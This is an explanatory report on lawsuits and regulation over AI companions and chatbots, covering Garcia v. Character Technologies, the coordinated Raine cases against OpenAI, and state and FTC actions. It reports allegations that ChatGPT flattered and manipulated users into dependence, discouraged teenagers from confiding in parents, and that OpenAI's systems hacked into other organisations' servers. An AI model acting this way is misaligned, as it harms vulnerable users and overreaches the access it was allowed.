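The time limit resembles the one California will apply to companions from July 2027. The rule on likes has no obvious equivalent, because nobody else sees a private chat. A similar settlement with a companion maker would have to cover features such as memory, personas and how the companion replies when a user says goodbye.

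### What a verdict shows about causation

A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, the same standard that Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply to social media. A verdict therefore gives some support to their claim that the product is unsafe. But jurors hear the same disputed studies as everyone else, and their decision doesn't strengthen the correlations in those studies.

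The meaning of a verdict also depends on which claim the jury decided. New Mexico's penalties depended on the number of violations, not on how many children Instagram had made ill. The California cases concern individuals, and courts there are using bellwether trials, test cases that help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. Such a verdict can establish, for legal purposes, that a platform harmed one young person, but not how many others it harmed or whether it caused the national rise in depression.

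Population studies can't settle an individual case either. If heavy users are R times as likely as light users to have some problem, and the whole difference is causal, the share of heavy users' cases that would not otherwise have occurred is

(R − 1) / R

In the PISA data, about 30 in 100 of the heaviest-using girls reported low life satisfaction, compared with about 20 in 100 light users, so R is 1.5 and the share is one third. Even on the assumption most favourable to the plaintiff, these figures alone would make it more likely than not that a particular unhappy girl in the heaviest-using group would have been unhappy anyway. Some American courts have therefore looked for evidence that a product at least doubles the risk. The British figures on depressive symptoms meet that test, with a ratio of 2.65 and a share of 62%, but they are not adjusted for other differences between the girls.

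Juries can also consider evidence about the individual, such as medical records and messages. In California, they decide whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so it need not have been the only cause. Evidence about the individual is unusually detailed in chatbot cases because the software keeps a record of the conversation. That record can prove what a chatbot told a teenager and when, but not what the teenager would have done without the chatbot.

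### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed.

Conway accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. In an earlier case, a mother had blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for her son's death, and the court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its expressive content. In another, a court treated the Lyft app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app. According to Rinkerman, Conway likewise held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims "arise from defects in the Character A.I. app" and not from ideas expressed in it.

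The distinction between design and expression is easier to draw for a ride-hailing app than for a companion. A missing age check is clearly part of a companion's design, but a jealous reply is both expression and the result of design choices about persona, training and memory. A court would leave little of the claim if it treated every harmful sentence as expression, and little of the free-speech defence if it treated them all as design.

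Conway also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and helped integrate its models into the app. This could matter in other cases, since a small companion company may be unable to pay large damages but may use a large company's model. On the failure-to-warn claim, Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway found this sufficient at that stage.

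Conway declined to rule, so early in the case, that a language model's outputs are protected speech. She did not rule that they are unprotected, so Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that sues AI companies, overstates the decision when it concludes that they "are not protected speech". She was ruling on a request to dismiss the suit, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

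### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI in San Francisco. In January 2026, a judge there coordinated 13 cases, including theirs, so that one court could handle the shared legal questions and exchange of evidence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December, the group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 cases.

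Most of the plaintiffs claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) identifies the central dispute as whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI says. Conway's ruling doesn't bind California courts, and OpenAI can also argue that a general-purpose chatbot differs from an app built around simulated characters.

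A newer case in the group concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. Unlike Raine, Habib died after OpenAI introduced parental controls and age estimation, so his case may test whether those safeguards were adequate, including for families who had no reason to set up the controls. His father told the newspaper that the family had not been worried about ChatGPT.

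OpenAI's defence in an adult case suggests what it is likely to argue in cases about teenagers. A widow has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be weaker if a teenager had plainly told ChatGPT that he wanted to die than if he had only dropped hints, which chatbots often miss.

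### States and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its ten-count consumer protection suit also seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). The attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already begun an investigation, which he widened to consider criminal charges. In September he asked the court for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT in Florida. He cited harm to minors and incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked into other organisations' servers, according to Sutton's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

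On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main charge as deception. The states say that OpenAI called its products safe while people inside the company were warning of dangers. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, bringing the number of states to ten.

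The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update supports part of this, because the company admitted that it had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. The account doesn't show that OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot, and the company withdrew the update within days. Arizona alleges more specifically that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it, a claim investigators could check against the logs.

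*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the eight states want penalties, damages, deletion of data and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it meets safety conditions. Companion use is only one of several issues in the case, and a settlement might do more about data or autonomous agents than about teenagers' attachment to chatbots.

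OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for young users that many other AI products lack, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Levy that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry". Such policies would serve OpenAI's interests, but the point is fair, because if only ChatGPT had to change, a lonely 14-year-old could switch to an app with fewer safeguards.

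The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test AI companions for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The FTC can demand such information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law, so the orders do not mean the FTC found any wrongdoing.

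### Lawsuits compared with rules set in advance

Lawsuits can uncover facts that regulators and researchers rarely see. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence, plaintiffs can demand internal tests, rejected designs and employees' warnings. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that companies may face these demands even in cases they eventually win. The public learned of Meta's Project Mercury through a lawsuit. In a case about AI companions, discovery could reveal how much weight a company gave to the time users spent, or what it knew about its heaviest young users. But a settlement can keep such evidence private.

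The threat of discovery gives companies reasons both to carry out safety studies and to avoid them. Rinkerman lists the failure to carry out adequate studies, despite a known increase in risk, among the grounds for punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensation for the injury. But any unwelcome result may become evidence against the company. California removes the choice, at least on paper, by requiring companies to assess risks before release.

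Liability also comes late. The states that settled with Meta in August 2026 had sued in 2023, so a user who was 13 when they sued was about 16 when they settled. The prospect of damages can still prevent harm if companies expect to pay for most of the harm they cause, but they often won't. In an invented example, a feature does $1 million of harm to each of 50 families, and removing it would cost the company $10 million. If only five families sue and all win, the company pays $5 million, so keeping the feature is cheaper even though it does $50 million of harm. If punitive damages tripled the payments to $15 million, removing it would be cheaper.

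Lawsuits over companions may be rare, because many parents don't know what their child discusses with one. Families who do sue are likely to have suffered something sudden and terrible. If a boy gradually stops seeing his friends, there is no date of injury, and his parents would find it very hard to prove that the companion was the reason. Liability is therefore better suited to cases where a companion fails in a crisis than to cases where it gradually replaces friends.

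Rules set in advance can apply to every company and take effect before anyone is hurt, but legislators have to guess which features are dangerous. New York's 12-hour limit on memory shows how a guess can go wrong. A court can fit its order to the evidence in a case. In New Mexico, the judge's order included restrictions on chatbots, but it binds only Meta.
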